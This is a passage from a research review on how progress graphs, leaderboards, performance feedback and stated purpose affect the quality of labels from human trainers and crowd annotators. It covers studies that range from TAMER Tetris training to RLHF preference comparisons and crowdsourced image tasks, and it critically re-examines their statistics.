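| People analysed | 16 | 16 | 19 |
| Time spent training | 1 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| Moves watched in training | 1 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
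| Key presses | 1 | 1.7 | 3.9 |
| Lines cleared per game by the final agent | 926.5 | 1,241.8 | 645.1 |

The wording of both papers is unclear about the size of these increases. The 2013 paper reports "220% more" training time, which would literally mean 3.2 times as much, and the 2015 article reports "2.2 times more". If both phrases are meant literally, every ratio in the table would be higher by one.

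The two graphs affected people differently. Those who saw the graph of lines cleared watched far more moves than people with no graph, but gave fewer ratings per move. Those who saw the uncertainty graph gave more ratings per move.

The agents trained with the progress graph cleared 34% more lines than those trained with no graph, and the agents trained with the uncertainty graph cleared 30% fewer. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.27 and p = 0.24). These p-values come from one-tailed tests, which count only differences in one direction. Two-tailed tests would roughly double them. According to the abstract of the 2015 article, performance increased in response to the progress graph, but the data do not establish this.

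Tetris scores also vary so much between agents that groups of 16 are too small to settle the question. In another TAMER experiment with 79 trainers, 23 agents cleared at most one line per game late in training, while 47 cleared more than a hundred. The 315-line gap between the progress-graph group and the no-graph group in Li and colleagues' experiment adds up to about 5,000 lines across 16 agents, which a few exceptionally good agents could account for.

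If there was a real benefit, it probably came from better judgements early on rather than from the extra training time. The agents made nearly all their improvement within the first 600 moves, and most of the additional training came after that.

### Why the uncertainty graph could mislead

Li and colleagues treated the agent as uncertain about a position if the trainer had never rated anything similar. They took the three rated positions closest to the current one and calculated

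uncertainty = 0.55d₁ + 0.30d₂ + 0.15d₃

where d₁ is the distance to the closest of them, measured across the game's features, and d₂ and d₃ are the distances to the next two. They chose this simple measure because they expected it to draw as much feedback as possible.

If the three distances are 10, 12 and 20, the uncertainty is 5.5 + 3.6 + 3.0 = 12.1. When the trainer presses a key, the current position becomes a rated position at distance 0. The three closest distances are then 0, 10 and 12, and the uncertainty falls to 0 + 3.0 + 1.8 = 4.8.

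The formula does not depend on which key the trainer pressed, so rewarding a terrible move shrinks the bar exactly as much as punishing it. A trainer who wants to shrink the bar can press any key, and one with no opinion about a move gets the same visible result from guessing as from thinking hard about it.

The researchers suspected that some trainers had started trying to improve the bar instead of the model's play. They cite the management saying "you get what you measure", which means that people shown a number tend to improve it at the expense of other goals. Trainers who tried to increase the number of lines cleared were still doing their job, because clearing lines was the aim of the game, but the uncertainty score only recorded where they had given feedback.

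Li and colleagues used a simulation to test whether this explanation could account for the results. They took the real feedback from people who had seen no graph, added random rewards or punishments to a random share of the moves those people had left unrated, and trained new agents on the altered data. When they filled in 25% of the unrated moves, the simulated agents closely matched the real uncertainty group in both final score and average uncertainty.

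The match worsened over time. A rate of 25% fitted the first 400 moves, but 50% fitted the later ones better. The researchers suggest that trainers became more distracted once the agent had stopped improving. This makes sense if the bar was by then the only thing on the screen they could change.

The simulation shows that random presses could have produced the result, but the researchers did not observe anyone pressing at random. They also found that the uncertainty group rated a much wider range of positions than the other groups, including many with blocks piled up in the middle. Honest ratings of unhelpful positions might also have harmed the agents, but the simulation didn't test this.

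Among people who saw the uncertainty graph, those who scored higher on empathy in a questionnaire tended to train worse agents (a correlation of −0.73). Perhaps they felt more need to respond to an agent that seemed unsure. But only 38 people across all three groups filled in the questionnaire, and this was one of 24 correlations the researchers calculated, so it could easily be chance. People who described themselves as competitive did not train their agents more or produce better ones, even when they saw the progress graph.

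### Believing that the agent is learning

A progress display gives trainers information, but it also reminds them that their feedback has an effect. Knox, Glass and colleagues tested the effect of that belief separately in *How humans teach agents* (2012), again with TAMER and Tetris. They told 27 students at the University of Texas that the agent was learning from their feedback, and another 30 that they were only critiquing a recording of an agent learning. In fact, every agent was learning from the person watching it.

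Both groups therefore saw an agent change in response to their own key presses, but only the first group knew they were responsible. Beforehand, some of the researchers expected the teachers to ease off once the agent was playing reasonably well, while others expected them to pay closer attention.

The two groups gave feedback equally often, as far as the researchers could tell, and trained equally good agents. To check whether the results were evidence of similarity or there was just too little data, the researchers calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two explanations fit the same results. The results for agent performance were 4.28 times as probable if there was no difference between the groups as under a standard range of possible differences. For the frequency of feedback, the figure was 4.67. By a common convention, values above 3 count as substantial evidence.

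The participants may already have been giving about as much feedback as they could. They were asked to press a key whenever the agent made a good or bad move, and both groups responded often. Knox and colleagues thought the rate was high enough to hide differences between the groups, so in their next experiment they asked people to reward or punish the agent only when they felt it was necessary. People could also watch and understand the game, so a student who saw a stack of blocks getting too high may have been able to judge the move without knowing that an agent was learning.

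### Agents that play worse when feedback slackens

In the second experiment, Knox and colleagues changed how the agent played instead of adding anything to the screen. They thought trainers might give more feedback if the agent played badly whenever their attention drifted, and that more feedback would produce a better agent.

The experiment split 79 trainers into three groups. For 19 of them, the agent always made the move with the highest predicted reward. For 30, the agent became more likely to choose a worse move when the trainer had recently given less feedback. After a long unbroken run of rated moves, one unrated move cut the measure of recent feedback from 100% to 20%. For the other 30, the agent made worse moves on a schedule copied from a trainer in the second group, so the pattern was similar but did not respond to the person watching.

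Agents that always played their best move during training later performed significantly better than agents that made deliberate mistakes, whether in reaction to their trainers (p = 0.015) or on a copied schedule (p = 0.024). The researchers switched off the deliberate mistakes for testing, so the gap reflects what the agents had learned.

Across all 79 trainers, feedback did not rise significantly. The increase appears only in a smaller analysis of trainers whose agents regularly cleared more than ten lines, starting from the third stage of training. The researchers narrowed the sample because they reasoned that deliberate mistakes hardly stand out when an agent's best moves are also poor. This left 16 trainers with well-behaved agents and ten in each of the other groups. Trainers whose agents reacted to them gave more feedback than those with well-behaved agents, but the difference was only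 marginally significant (p < 0.1).

The full sample in *How humans teach agents* doesn't support the claim that the manipulation increased feedback, although the claim appears in the paper's discussion and later papers have repeated it. Choosing trainers by how well their agents did also breaks the random assignment, since people who succeed with a misbehaving agent may be unusually attentive to begin with.

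Knox and colleagues give two possible reasons why the agents were worse. One is that deliberate mistakes produce positions a good player would rarely reach, so the feedback mostly teaches the agent to tell mediocre moves from terrible ones. The other is that the bad play may have frustrated people and made them judge less carefully. The researchers proposed testing these explanations by relabelling every move with one fixed rule. The difference between the agents would remain if the positions caused it and disappear if the trainers' judgments did.

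### Leaderboards

The 2013 Tetris paper ended with a plan for a tournament in which trainers would compete. *Leveraging Social Networks to Motivate Humans to Train Agents* (Li, Hung and colleagues, 2014) compared four versions of the training screen in a Facebook study with 85 users. One was the ordinary screen, and another had the graph of past performance. A third added a leaderboard ranking the user's agent against those of Facebook friends and all other participants. The fourth had the leaderboard and also notified users of their position when they were away.

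People with a leaderboard trained their agents for longer and rated more moves than people with only the performance graph, and their agents cleared more lines on average. The 2014 paper reports significance tests for the amount of training but not for the agents' scores. It also reports that people who moved the mouse over the leaderboard more often trained better agents, with correlations of about 0.7. The ranking may have motivated them, or people whose agents were doing well may have liked to check their rank.

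Notifications increased average training time further but lowered the median, which suggests that a few keen people trained much more while the typical person did not. According to the 2014 paper, the notifications didn't improve the agents any further. *Social interaction for efficient agent learning from human reward* (Li, Whiteson and colleagues, 2018) also describes a study with 85 participants but says that notifications did improve the agents' learning. The later article considers a second way of scoring the agents, based on what trainers could have been aiming for. This may explain some of the difference, but the benefit of notifications remains doubtful.

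The largest TAMER study took place at NEMO, a science museum in Amsterdam. Li and colleagues recruited 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 and analysed data from 498. Families and groups of friends sat in the same room for up to 15 minutes, each person training an agent to play a version of Super Mario Bros. Every screen showed a graph of the agent's scores. For 289 people, the screen also showed a leaderboard with the names and latest scores of the others in their group. The researchers separately told about half the participants that their facial expressions would help to train the agent, although only their key presses did.

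Li and colleagues conclude that the study supports their earlier findings about competition. The study can't show whether a progress graph helps, because everybody had one. It also isn't a good test of whether a leaderboard makes careless people careful, because the analysis left out 63 visitors, including some who had got stuck and alternated rewards and punishments in quick succession. An improvement would have been easiest to see in these people.

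### A dashboard for comparing robot movements

A more recent study, *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025), used preference comparisons, as RLHF does, but again for movement rather than text. Its dashboard shows all the latest video clips of a simulated robot on a circular chart, with similar movements next to each other. Users can select two groups of clips and say which group is better. Coloured lines mark comparisons they have already made, and grey lines suggest new ones.

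The Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence (FCAI) says in a news item, *Better AI models by incorporating user feedback into training*, that the dashboard improved RLHF by 60%. The figure comes from a study of ten people who used reinforcement learning in their daily work. After half an hour of practice, each person trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, once with the dashboard and once with ordinary comparisons of two clips. The researchers varied which method people used first. With each method, people gave feedback for seven three-minute rounds, and the system retrained the robot after each round.

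Robots trained with the dashboard earned an average reward of 1,043, 60.9% more than the 648 earned by those trained with ordinary comparisons. The dashboard produced the better robot for seven of the ten people. Kompatscher and colleagues say the sample was too small to claim statistical significance. The 69.34% figure given first in their abstract comes from simulated users on six tasks and involved no human judgement.

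People also produced 86.7% more preferences in the same time, but the software can turn one decision into several preferences. Comparing a group of five clips with a group of three, for example, produces five pairs. When every method in the simulations was limited to the same number of pairs, the dashboard's advantage over ordinary comparisons shrank and was no longer significant (p = 0.08). Much of the benefit may therefore come from getting more labels out of each decision.

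The experts made slightly fewer mistakes with the dashboard, getting 10.8% of preferences wrong compared with 12.8% with the ordinary method. The researchers could count mistakes because they had told everyone to judge movement to the right first, then height. Nine of the ten felt more in control with the dashboard, and one called the ordinary method "slightly boring and repetitive". The experts also found the dashboard harder to use, and the researchers warn that an inattentive user could quickly create many bad labels, since each choice produces several pairs.

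Both methods showed people new clips after each round of training, so everyone could see the robot getting better or worse. The dashboard added an overview and let people choose what to compare, so it isn't really a progress display. Kompatscher and colleagues deliberately left out the reward model's scores because they wanted users to follow their own preferences.

The study's software also used uncertainty more safely than the Tetris bar graph did. It trained three reward models and suggested the comparisons on which their predictions differed most. This showed users where more feedback might be useful without giving them a bar that they could shrink by pressing any key.

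### What changes when annotators judge isolated pairs of text

Unlike a TAMER trainer, an annotator who compares chat-model answers doesn't see the consequences of a mistake. The annotator moves from one unrelated prompt to the next, and the trained model may not exist until weeks later. The annotator may never use it. For example, an annotator who prefers the long, wrong answer about cooked rice doesn't see the model give similar advice to someone else.

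Even if a requester showed annotators a graph of the model's progress, each person would have little effect on it. In a pool of 40 people who share the work equally, each supplies 2.5% of the labels, while someone training their own Tetris agent supplies all of them. Whatever pride or curiosity kept people watching their own agent might be much weaker for a model they share with dozens of strangers.

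Progress is harder to plot for a chat model than for a Tetris player, whose count of cleared lines doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The obvious measures for a chat model are the reward model's score and the share of people who prefer the new version to the old one, and both depend on annotators' judgements. If annotators have been favouring long answers, both measures will rise as the model's answers get longer, and the graph could encourage annotators to keep using length as a shortcut for judging quality.

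The clearest effect of the Tetris graph was longer training sessions, which are also less useful to a company that pays for labels, because it can pay the same annotators for more hours or hire new ones. The company needs better judgements, and the evidence that a progress graph improves them is a difference in Tetris scores that could be due to chance.

The problem with the uncertainty graph is likely to occur in tasks other than Tetris, because any display that responds equally to good and bad labels gives people a reason to label without thinking. A bar showing how many comparisons are left in a batch has the same problem, since random clicking fills it fastest.

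Some annotators get to know the language model they are training. In 2022, Anthropic's crowd workers talked with the assistant as it changed from week to week, so those who stayed long enough could have noticed the changes. Their low agreement with the researchers doesn't show whether this contact helped, because Anthropic did not compare them with workers who judged the same replies without ever talking to the model.

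## Does telling annotators how well they are doing improve their labels?

Annotators can learn which of their labels were wrong from performance feedback, but not from a progress graph. Researchers have tested such feedback on crowd workers who wrote product reviews, drew boxes around faces, compared the nutrients in meals and wrote multiple-choice questions. In most of these experiments, feedback from an expert or an answer key improved the work. None of the experiments used preference comparisons of a model's outputs. OpenAI gave feedback to annotators who made such comparisons for its 2020 summary project, but couldn't isolate the feedback's effect.

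### Kinds of feedback and how they might work

In *Shepherding the Crowd Yields Better Work*, Dow, Kulkarni and colleagues (2012) sort feedback by its timing, detail and source. Crowd workers at the time usually learned only whether the requester had accepted or rejected their work. This came days after they finished, when they might have forgotten the task and might never see another like it. Workers can still use feedback they get during the task, but someone has to read their work quickly to provide it.

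A requester can also give more detail, such as a score on each of several criteria or a written comment. The feedback can come from the requester, another worker or an automatic comparison with a known answer, or workers can assess themselves against a checklist. Dow and colleagues point out that experts, who seem the natural choice to give feedback, often underestimate how hard a task is for beginners.

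Feedback might improve labels by teaching annotators the task. An annotator who learns that two weeks is far too long to keep cooked rice can catch the same error in another answer. Feedback might also sustain effort, because annotators know that someone is checking. Teaching should still help after the feedback stops, at least on similar items, whereas extra effort may fade once nobody is checking, so the requester may have to keep paying for feedback. Feedback could also raise average quality without improving anyone's work, by driving weaker annotators away.

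### Expert comments and self-assessment

In May 2011, Dow and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments, to review six products they owned. All the workers first read the main criteria for a good review and some good and bad examples. Everyone who finished earned $1.50, whatever the quality of their reviews.

The researchers assigned workers in rotation to three groups. The first group wrote all six reviews without feedback. The second filled in a checklist after each review, with statements such as "I compared this product to others". For the third group, a member of the research team filled in the same checklist, gave a score from 1 to 9 and could add a comment. This assessor read each review while the worker wrote the next, so workers saw the feedback on their first review, for example, before starting their third. Workers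 in the second and third groups could revise their reviews.

Self-assessment and expert assessment both led to better-rated reviews than no feedback, and the reviews in both groups improved over the series. Expert assessment didn't produce better reviews than self-assessment, although people who received it revised more and wrote more. It also took far more of the researchers' time. Assessing the reviews from all three groups took about 60 hours.

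Self-assessment tells people nothing they couldn't have worked out themselves, and these workers had already read the main criteria in the instructions. The benefit therefore seems to have come from having to apply the criteria to their own work straight after writing it. For preference comparisons, a requester could do something similar by adding just one question after each choice, asking annotators whether they had checked the facts in both answers.

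The experiment has two weaknesses. First, the paper reports that 207 people wrote reviews, but its introduction gives the number of participants as 105. If the smaller number is the people who finished, about half dropped out, and a group could have looked better because its careless members left. Second, the person who gave the expert feedback also scored the reviews. That person didn't know which group a review came from, but workers could still have raised their scores by learning what this assessor liked. Other crowd workers also rated the reviews, but they used the same checklist. Because a product review has no correct answer, it's hard to tell whether the writing improved or just fit the checklist more closely.

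### Gold questions that annotators can see

Requesters normally use gold questions only to catch poor annotators. In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021) also used them to teach annotators. The annotators didn't know in advance which items were gold questions, but right after answering one they saw the accepted answer next to their own.

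The task was to draw a box around every face in a photo. The 140 photos contained between one and 14 faces each. For each face, the researchers compared the annotator's box with the correct one:

accuracy = area where the boxes overlap / total area the two boxes cover

A perfect box scores 100%, and a missed face scores 0%. An annotator who boxes nine out of ten faces with 82% accuracy and misses the tenth therefore averages 73.8%, almost exactly the average for annotators without feedback (73.7%).

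Annotators averaged 75.5% whether they saw a gold question about once every five photos or saw all their gold questions at the start. Annotators who saw gold questions often at first and then less often averaged 75.7%.

The timing made more difference over a long session. Annotators who received no feedback, or received it all at the start, became less accurate as they did more photos, while accuracy stayed steady among those who kept getting feedback. This looks more like an effect on effort than on knowledge, since people are unlikely to forget how to draw a box around a face within a session. If annotators who received feedback did try harder, they didn't take longer, spending between 166 and 177 seconds on a photo, compared with 183 seconds for those who received none.

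A gain of about two points is small, and feedback may not have caused all of it. The annotators also read a warning that they could lose future work if they did poorly on gold questions. Many left after a few photos, which Hettiachchi and colleagues welcomed as a sign that the checks had put some people off. The significance tests count each submission separately, although only 24 people did all the work in the group without feedback, and some annotators did more than others.

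A later version reached 79.3%, and most of the improvement was on photos with many faces. It showed annotators their running accuracy at the top of the screen, but it also paid bonuses and blocked people who kept failing, so feedback alone may not explain the larger gain.

Showing annotators the accepted answers to gold questions also has practical drawbacks. Annotators can then recognise those questions when they see them again, and may be able to warn others through browser plug-ins. But they can also report accepted answers that are wrong, which they cannot do when the requester hides them.

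### Explanations that carry over to new items

In *Working in Pairs*, Ho and Yin (2018) tested directly whether discussing tasks with another worker still improves people's answers after the discussions stop. Each Mechanical Turk worker did six short tasks. Some workers did the first two in pairs. Each person answered alone, talked to their partner in a chat room for two minutes and could then change their answer. The other workers did the first two tasks alone. Everyone did the next two alone, so comparing the groups on those tasks would show whether the discussions had taught people something.

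The researchers ran this experiment with three kinds of task: telling huskies from malamutes, reading number plates and transcribing short audio clips. Between 250 and 388 people took part in each. Discussion reduced errors on the items that people discussed. For the dog photos, about 10% of the majority-vote labels were wrong after discussion, compared with about 20% when people had worked alone. But workers who had discussed items did no better on the next two tasks than those who hadn't.

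The experiment also shows that more effort doesn't always improve labels. Workers who knew that they would soon discuss a dog photo with a partner spent 21 seconds on their first answer instead of 16, but their answers weren't significantly better. People who can't tell the two breeds apart gain little from looking for longer. On the audio clips, however, knowing about the partner did improve people's first answers.

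Ho and Yin then tried questions about nutrition, such as which of two meals contains more protein. In some versions, workers who had discussed a question also learned whether their final answer was right and read an expert's explanation for at least 15 seconds. The researchers also varied whether the next questions, which everyone answered alone, covered the same topics.

| After the discussion | Next questions | Workers | Better answers than workers who began alone? |
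|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | Same topics | 386 | No (p = 0.84) |
| Expert explanation | Random topics | 432 | No (p = 0.38) |
| Expert explanation | Same topics | 334 | Yes (p = 0.019) |

Ho and Yin found a likely reason in the chat logs. Two workers might agree that a meal with peanut butter has more protein than one with banana, but that doesn't help much if the next question compares peanut butter with cream cheese. The expert's explanation gave workers a general rule, that nuts and nut butters are good sources of protein.

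In a follow-up with 494 workers, everyone read the expert explanations but only some discussed the questions. On the next questions, those who had discussed made errors 27.3% of the time and those who had worked alone 22.7%, a difference that wasn't significant (p = 0.093). Ho and Yin therefore credit the earlier gain to the explanations. Their reasoning is plausible, but because everyone in the follow-up read the explanations, it relies on comparing separate experiments. The gain appeared in one of three versions, and the researchers measured it on the next two questions in the same sitting, so we don't know whether it would have lasted until the next day.

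This kind of learning may be too narrow for much preference data. An explanation of the mistake about rice might help an annotator judge advice on storing chicken, but it won't help them judge code, and annotators of chat-model answers may see both in the same hour. To help with both, feedback would have to teach a more general habit, such as checking factual claims before considering style.

A study of language data suggests that the source of feedback matters too. Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, asked crowd workers to write multiple-choice questions that would be difficult for language models, and randomly assigned them to one of four procedures. Asking workers to explain their questions didn't make the questions harder. The researchers also tried training workers, then repeatedly collecting their questions, sending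 feedback and choosing who could continue. This made the questions harder when experts made the judgements, but not when other crowd workers did.

The researchers measured difficulty partly by the gap between human and model accuracy. A wide gap is a sign of good questions, because people can answer them and models often can't. On questions that people answered unanimously, the gap was on average twice as large with the expert procedure as with the basic one.

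Experts may have given better feedback than the crowd, but they may also have been better at choosing whom to keep. The results don't separate these two explanations. The results also don't show that feedback from other workers is always useless, and Hettiachchi and colleagues cite research in which it improved the work of organised groups.

### When annotators correct the requester

Feedback depends on the requester having asked a clear question. *In Search of Ambiguity*, by Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease (2021), describes a way to find where the question is unclear before labelling begins. Crowd workers read the instructions, search the web for images that the instructions don't clearly cover, and give each image a short name that describes the problem. The requester marks some of these images as a yes or a no, and software adds them to the instructions. Other workers then label the data.

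The researchers tried this with the question "Is there a dog in this image?" One worker sent a picture of a chihuahua called "toy dog", and they learned that the term covers small breeds as well as children's toys. Another sent a picture of a man, which looked like spam until the researchers realised he was the television personality Dog the Bounty Hunter.

To test the new instructions, Pradhan and colleagues used six sets of correct answers for the same 40 images. In one version, the imaginary requester wanted to train a model to avoid animals and so counted wolves and foxes as dogs. Nine people labelled each image. The table shows how often they gave the answer the requester wanted in three of the six versions.

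| What the instructions included | Dogs only | Dogs, wolves and foxes | "Fake dogs", meaning similar animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 75.6% | 70.1% | 47.8% |
| Random examples | 83.0% | 66.4% | 59.0% |
| Pictures of unclear cases | 88.0% | 89.5% | 68.5% |
| Names of unclear cases | 91.0% | 91.0% | 79.0% |
| Pictures and names | 91.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% |

Names alone worked better than pictures alone in all six versions. As with the nutrition questions, annotators seem to apply a general description to new items better than a single case. They could also generalise without being given a description. When the instructions ruled out robot dogs but didn't mention stuffed toys, annotators got at least 89% of answers about stuffed toys right, compared with 22% when the instructions had random examples.

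With random examples, annotators got only about 42% of the ambiguous images right in the two less intuitive versions, and the majority vote of nine people was wrong, so buying more labels wouldn't have helped. A shared shortcut produces the same pattern, but these annotators weren't necessarily careless. They may have thought, reasonably, that a wolf isn't a dog. A requester who relied on hidden gold questions could have dismissed them for it.

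The improvement is probably larger than most requesters would see. The researchers acted as the requester, so they knew exactly what the instructions had to convey, and some of the test images came from the same kind of search for ambiguous cases. The principle still applies to preference comparisons, where annotators could point out, for example, that the instructions leave unclear whether a short correct answer beats a fuller one with a minor error. In 2020, OpenAI's annotators could raise such questions in the chat room, but only after they had started labelling.

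### When no answer is correct

Only the requester can decide whether a wolf should count as a dog, so it makes sense to judge those labels by what the requester intended. This approach is much harder to defend when annotators choose which of two good answers they prefer, because feedback may then teach them little except the researchers' taste. Even the choice of examples can have this effect. In *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing*, Hettiachchi, Kostakos and Goncalves (2021) warn that training and feedback can bias the results towards the examples a requester happens to use.

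Feedback can make labels look better by raising agreement, while making them a less accurate record of what people like. Suppose that 60 of 100 annotators prefer the shorter of two correct answers, but the researchers prefer the longer one and mark the shorter one as a mistake. If half of the 60 then change their choice, agreement with the researchers rises from 40% to 70%, and agreement between two annotators rises from 52% to 58%. A reward model trained on the original votes would score the shorter answer 0.4 points higher, but one trained on the new votes would score the longer answer 0.8 points higher.

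Whether this counts as damage depends on which of Coyne's three roles the annotators have: stand-ins for the designers, sources of evidence, or people with authority to decide for a wider public.

When annotators stand in for the researchers, feedback from the researchers improves the labels almost by definition, because the labels are meant to reproduce the researchers' judgement. The InstructGPT team acknowledged that it was aligning the model to its own preferences. Coyne thinks this is acceptable for matters of style, such as whether a chatbot sounds excited or neutral, because a company has a legitimate interest in its product's tone.

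Feedback can also improve labels on factual questions, if the feedback is correct. Coyne's example is a medication dose, which an annotator may know as much about as the designers, or more. If the requester's accepted answer is wrong, feedback leads annotators to all make the same mistake instead of different ones. Annotators therefore need a way to challenge the answer, as they had in principle with the visible gold questions.

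Feedback is riskier when labels are meant to show what a community thinks. If a requester asks a representative group whether they themselves find a phrase offensive, correcting their answers destroys the information the requester wanted. Coyne advises against using gold questions in this case. If the requester instead asks annotators to predict what most people would say, feedback could improve those predictions, provided it came from a survey of the public and not from the researchers' own opinions.

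Researchers' feedback does the most harm when annotators are supposed to have authority over a question, such as whether a model should take sides in a political controversy. According to Coyne, worked examples that lead annotators to agree with the designers remove the independence that gave the group its authority. A company that did this and then presented the result as the public's choice would also be shifting responsibility for its own decision. The company could still tell annotators that they had misread an answer or pressed the wrong button, since it would not be telling them what to value.

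This is a philosophical argument, and Coyne calls for experiments on how such design choices affect annotators' judgements.

Withholding feedback doesn't guarantee that annotators will report their own preferences either. OpenAI asked InstructGPT's annotators to favour outputs that were helpful, truthful and harmless. Coyne argues that annotators couldn't tell from this whether to apply the company's standards, the public's or their own. Annotators will guess differently, so the labels will mix all three. A requester can avoid this by saying whose judgement it wants, without saying what that judgement should be.

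A single preference comparison makes this difficult because it usually combines several kinds of question. In the rice example, the storage time is a matter of fact and the best length is partly a matter of taste. An annotator who hears only that A was right may conclude that the researchers like short answers. Coyne recommends splitting such judgements into separate questions and treating each according to its purpose. A requester could then correct the annotator about the two-week storage time without commenting on the choice of length.

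## Does telling annotators what their labels are for improve the labels?

A requester who doesn't want to correct annotators' opinions can still tell them what their labels are for. The best evidence on whether this helps comes from a field experiment in which paid workers marked cells in medical images. Workers who heard that they were helping cancer researchers did more work but were hardly more accurate. Other experiments used photos of African rangeland, free-text image tags and a bargaining game. None used preference comparisons of a model's outputs. In the bargaining game, however, some players believed their choices would train an AI, and this belief changed what they chose.

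### Marking cells with and without a reason

In *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, Chandler and Kapelner (2012) hired 2,471 workers on Mechanical Turk, 1,318 in the United States and 1,153 in India. They posted the job under an alias among the site's ordinary tasks, so the workers didn't know they were in an experiment. Before earning anything, each worker had to pass a colour-blindness test, watch a three-minute video and take a quiz on the instructions.

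The job was to click on the exact centre of every cell in an image. Each image contained 90 cells and took about five minutes. The first image paid 10 cents, the second 9 cents, and so on down to 2 cents, which was the rate for every image after that. Workers could stop after any image and collect their money. A worker who stopped after five images earned 40 cents.

The researchers randomly assigned workers to three groups. The first group watched a video that thanked them, explained that researchers had more images than they could label, and described the targets as tumour cells. These workers heard "tumour", "cells" and similar words 16 times before they started, and the labelling screen had reminders in eight places. The second group received the same practical instructions but heard only about "objects of interest". The third group watched the second group's video and also saw a warning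 that the requester was testing its system and would pay them but save none of their clicks.

Chandler and Kapelner measured accuracy in two ways: the share of the 90 cells that a worker marked within five pixels of the centre, and the share marked within two pixels. Most workers did well on the five-pixel measure, so they based their main analysis on the two-pixel one.

| | Told it helps cancer research | Told no purpose | Told labels will be discarded |
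|---|---|---|---|
| Workers assigned | 845 | 798 | 828 |
| Labelled at least one image | 80.6% | 76.2% | 72.3% |
| Labelled five or more images | 45.6% | 37.1% | 34.3% |
| Cells marked within five pixels | 93.0% | 90.4% | 88.3% |
| Cells marked within two pixels | 67.6% | 65.1% | 61.4% |
| Rating of how meaningful the task was, out of 5 | 4.37 | 3.54 | 3.44 |

Allowing for differences between the two countries, telling workers the purpose raised the share who completed an image by 4.6 percentage points (p < 0.05) and the share who completed five or more by 8.5 points, an increase of about 23% (p < 0.001). The discard notice lowered participation by 4 points, a drop just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057), and had no clear effect on the number of images people labelled.

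The discard notice lowered two-pixel accuracy by 7.2 points (p < 0.001), or six to seven cells per image. Stating the purpose raised it by only 0.7 points, or less than one cell per image, and that difference wasn't significant.

The table shows a larger gain from the stated purpose, 2.5 points, because it weights every worker equally. The researchers' main test weights every image equally, so someone who labelled 20 images counts 20 times as much as someone who labelled one. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, the gain for the average worker is a little over two standard errors, which would normally count as significant. The purpose may therefore have made the typical worker slightly more careful. But a requester wants accurate labels across all the images, and the gain per image was close to zero. It was still only 1.4 points, and not significant, after the researchers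 adjusted for several factors, including how many images each worker had already done.

### Why the discard notice may have lowered accuracy

Workers who saw the discard notice were less accurate, but they didn't rate the task as significantly less meaningful than workers who weren't told a purpose. Chandler and Kapelner suggest that accuracy fell because people have no incentive to click carefully if they know that nobody will check. The notice removed both the purpose and the threat of checks, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Annotators who learn that a practice round or calibration batch won't count may also take less care over it.

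Attrition also affects how the accuracy results should be read. Random assignment made the three groups alike at the start, but some people left before producing anything the researchers could measure, so those who stayed may have differed between groups. More people left after seeing the discard notice, and Chandler and Kapelner presume that they would have done worse than those who stayed. If so, the notice did more harm than the measured 7.2 points.

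Attrition may also hide a benefit of telling workers the purpose, because knowing it kept some people who would otherwise have left. These people made up about 6% of the workers who stayed in that group. If they labelled as many images as the others but were 20 points less accurate, they would have lowered the group's average accuracy by about 1.1 points, which could hide a small improvement by everybody else. The researchers couldn't identify these people, so they couldn't test this.

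Chandler and Kapelner also argue that people will work for less when a task means more to them. Workers who were told about cancer research averaged $1.34 an hour, against $1.41 for those told no purpose and $1.49 for those who saw the discard notice. Neither the $1.34 nor the $1.49 differed significantly from the $1.41. The falling pay rate may explain some of the gap, because anyone who labeled more images earned less for each additional one.

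The researchers did not find that the stated purpose affected participation or output less in India than in the United States. They had expected a weaker effect in India because more workers there relied on the site as their main source of income. Accuracy in the United States rose by 3.9 points with a stated purpose, but this was only marginally significant (p = 0.092), and accuracy in India didn't improve.

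Some workers who received no explanation came up with their own. One said they had assumed that the "objects" were cells. Such guesses would make the groups more alike, so the effect of stating the purpose would look smaller.

The experiment required patience and a steady hand but very little judgement, because the researchers had chosen cells that were easy to recognise. Knowing that the blue circles were tumour cells gave workers a reason to click carefully, but it didn't help them decide what to click. Annotators who compare two chat-model answers have to make a judgement each time.

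### One extra sentence for unpaid volunteers

Lyons and Zhang (2019), in *Trade-offs in motivating volunteer effort*, got nearly the opposite result with unpaid contributors. They ran their experiment on Zooniverse, a website where volunteers help scientists by classifying images. Volunteers classified 1,061 photos that herders had taken of rangeland in northern Kenya, answering six yes-or-no questions about each photo, such as whether it showed any green grass and whether it was too blurry to use.

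The researchers made three versions of the project page and invited 1,100 randomly chosen Zooniverse users to each by email. All three versions gave the same scientific background. One invitation also said that contributions would help advance crowd science and machine-learning algorithms. Another said that volunteers would save the researchers time and replace paid student assistants. Each of these two versions repeated its message in one extra sentence on the project's opening page and another on its description page.

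Only 197 people took part, with 61 to 72 in each version. A classification counted as accurate only if the volunteer answered every question about the image correctly. With no added message, 35% of classifications were accurate, compared with 49% for people who read about machine learning (p = 0.03) and 45% for those who read about saving the researchers' time (p = 0.155).

A rise from 35% to 49% may sound larger than it is, because a single wrong answer makes the whole image count as wrong. If all six questions were equally hard and mistakes were unrelated, accuracy on a single question would have risen from about 84% to 89%.

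Volunteers who saw no added message classified significantly more images than either of the other groups, and more than twice as many as those who read about saving time. The number of accurate classifications did not differ significantly between the groups. The total time spent on the project didn't change either, so the messages seem to have led volunteers to classify fewer images and take more care over each one.

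The added sentences may also have attracted different people. Volunteers read the invitation before choosing whether to take part, and Lyons and Zhang say they can't separate a change in who contributed from a change in how hard contributors tried. In a survey that fewer than half of the volunteers answered, those who had seen no added message reported spending more time on Zooniverse each month than those who had read about saving the researchers' time. Perhaps the page without an added message appealed to regulars who were used to clicking quickly.

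The abstract reports that both messages significantly increased quality, but the result for the message about saving time doesn't support this. The result for the message about machine learning is stronger, though the groups were small. They had also all read the same account of the wider project, so the result shows the effect of one extra sentence on people who already knew something about the purpose. The researchers scored only answers about photos on which their reference labels agreed. This left out photos without a clear answer, so accuracy here, as in the cell experiment, mostly reflects how carefully people looked.

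### Purpose as a hint about what to notice

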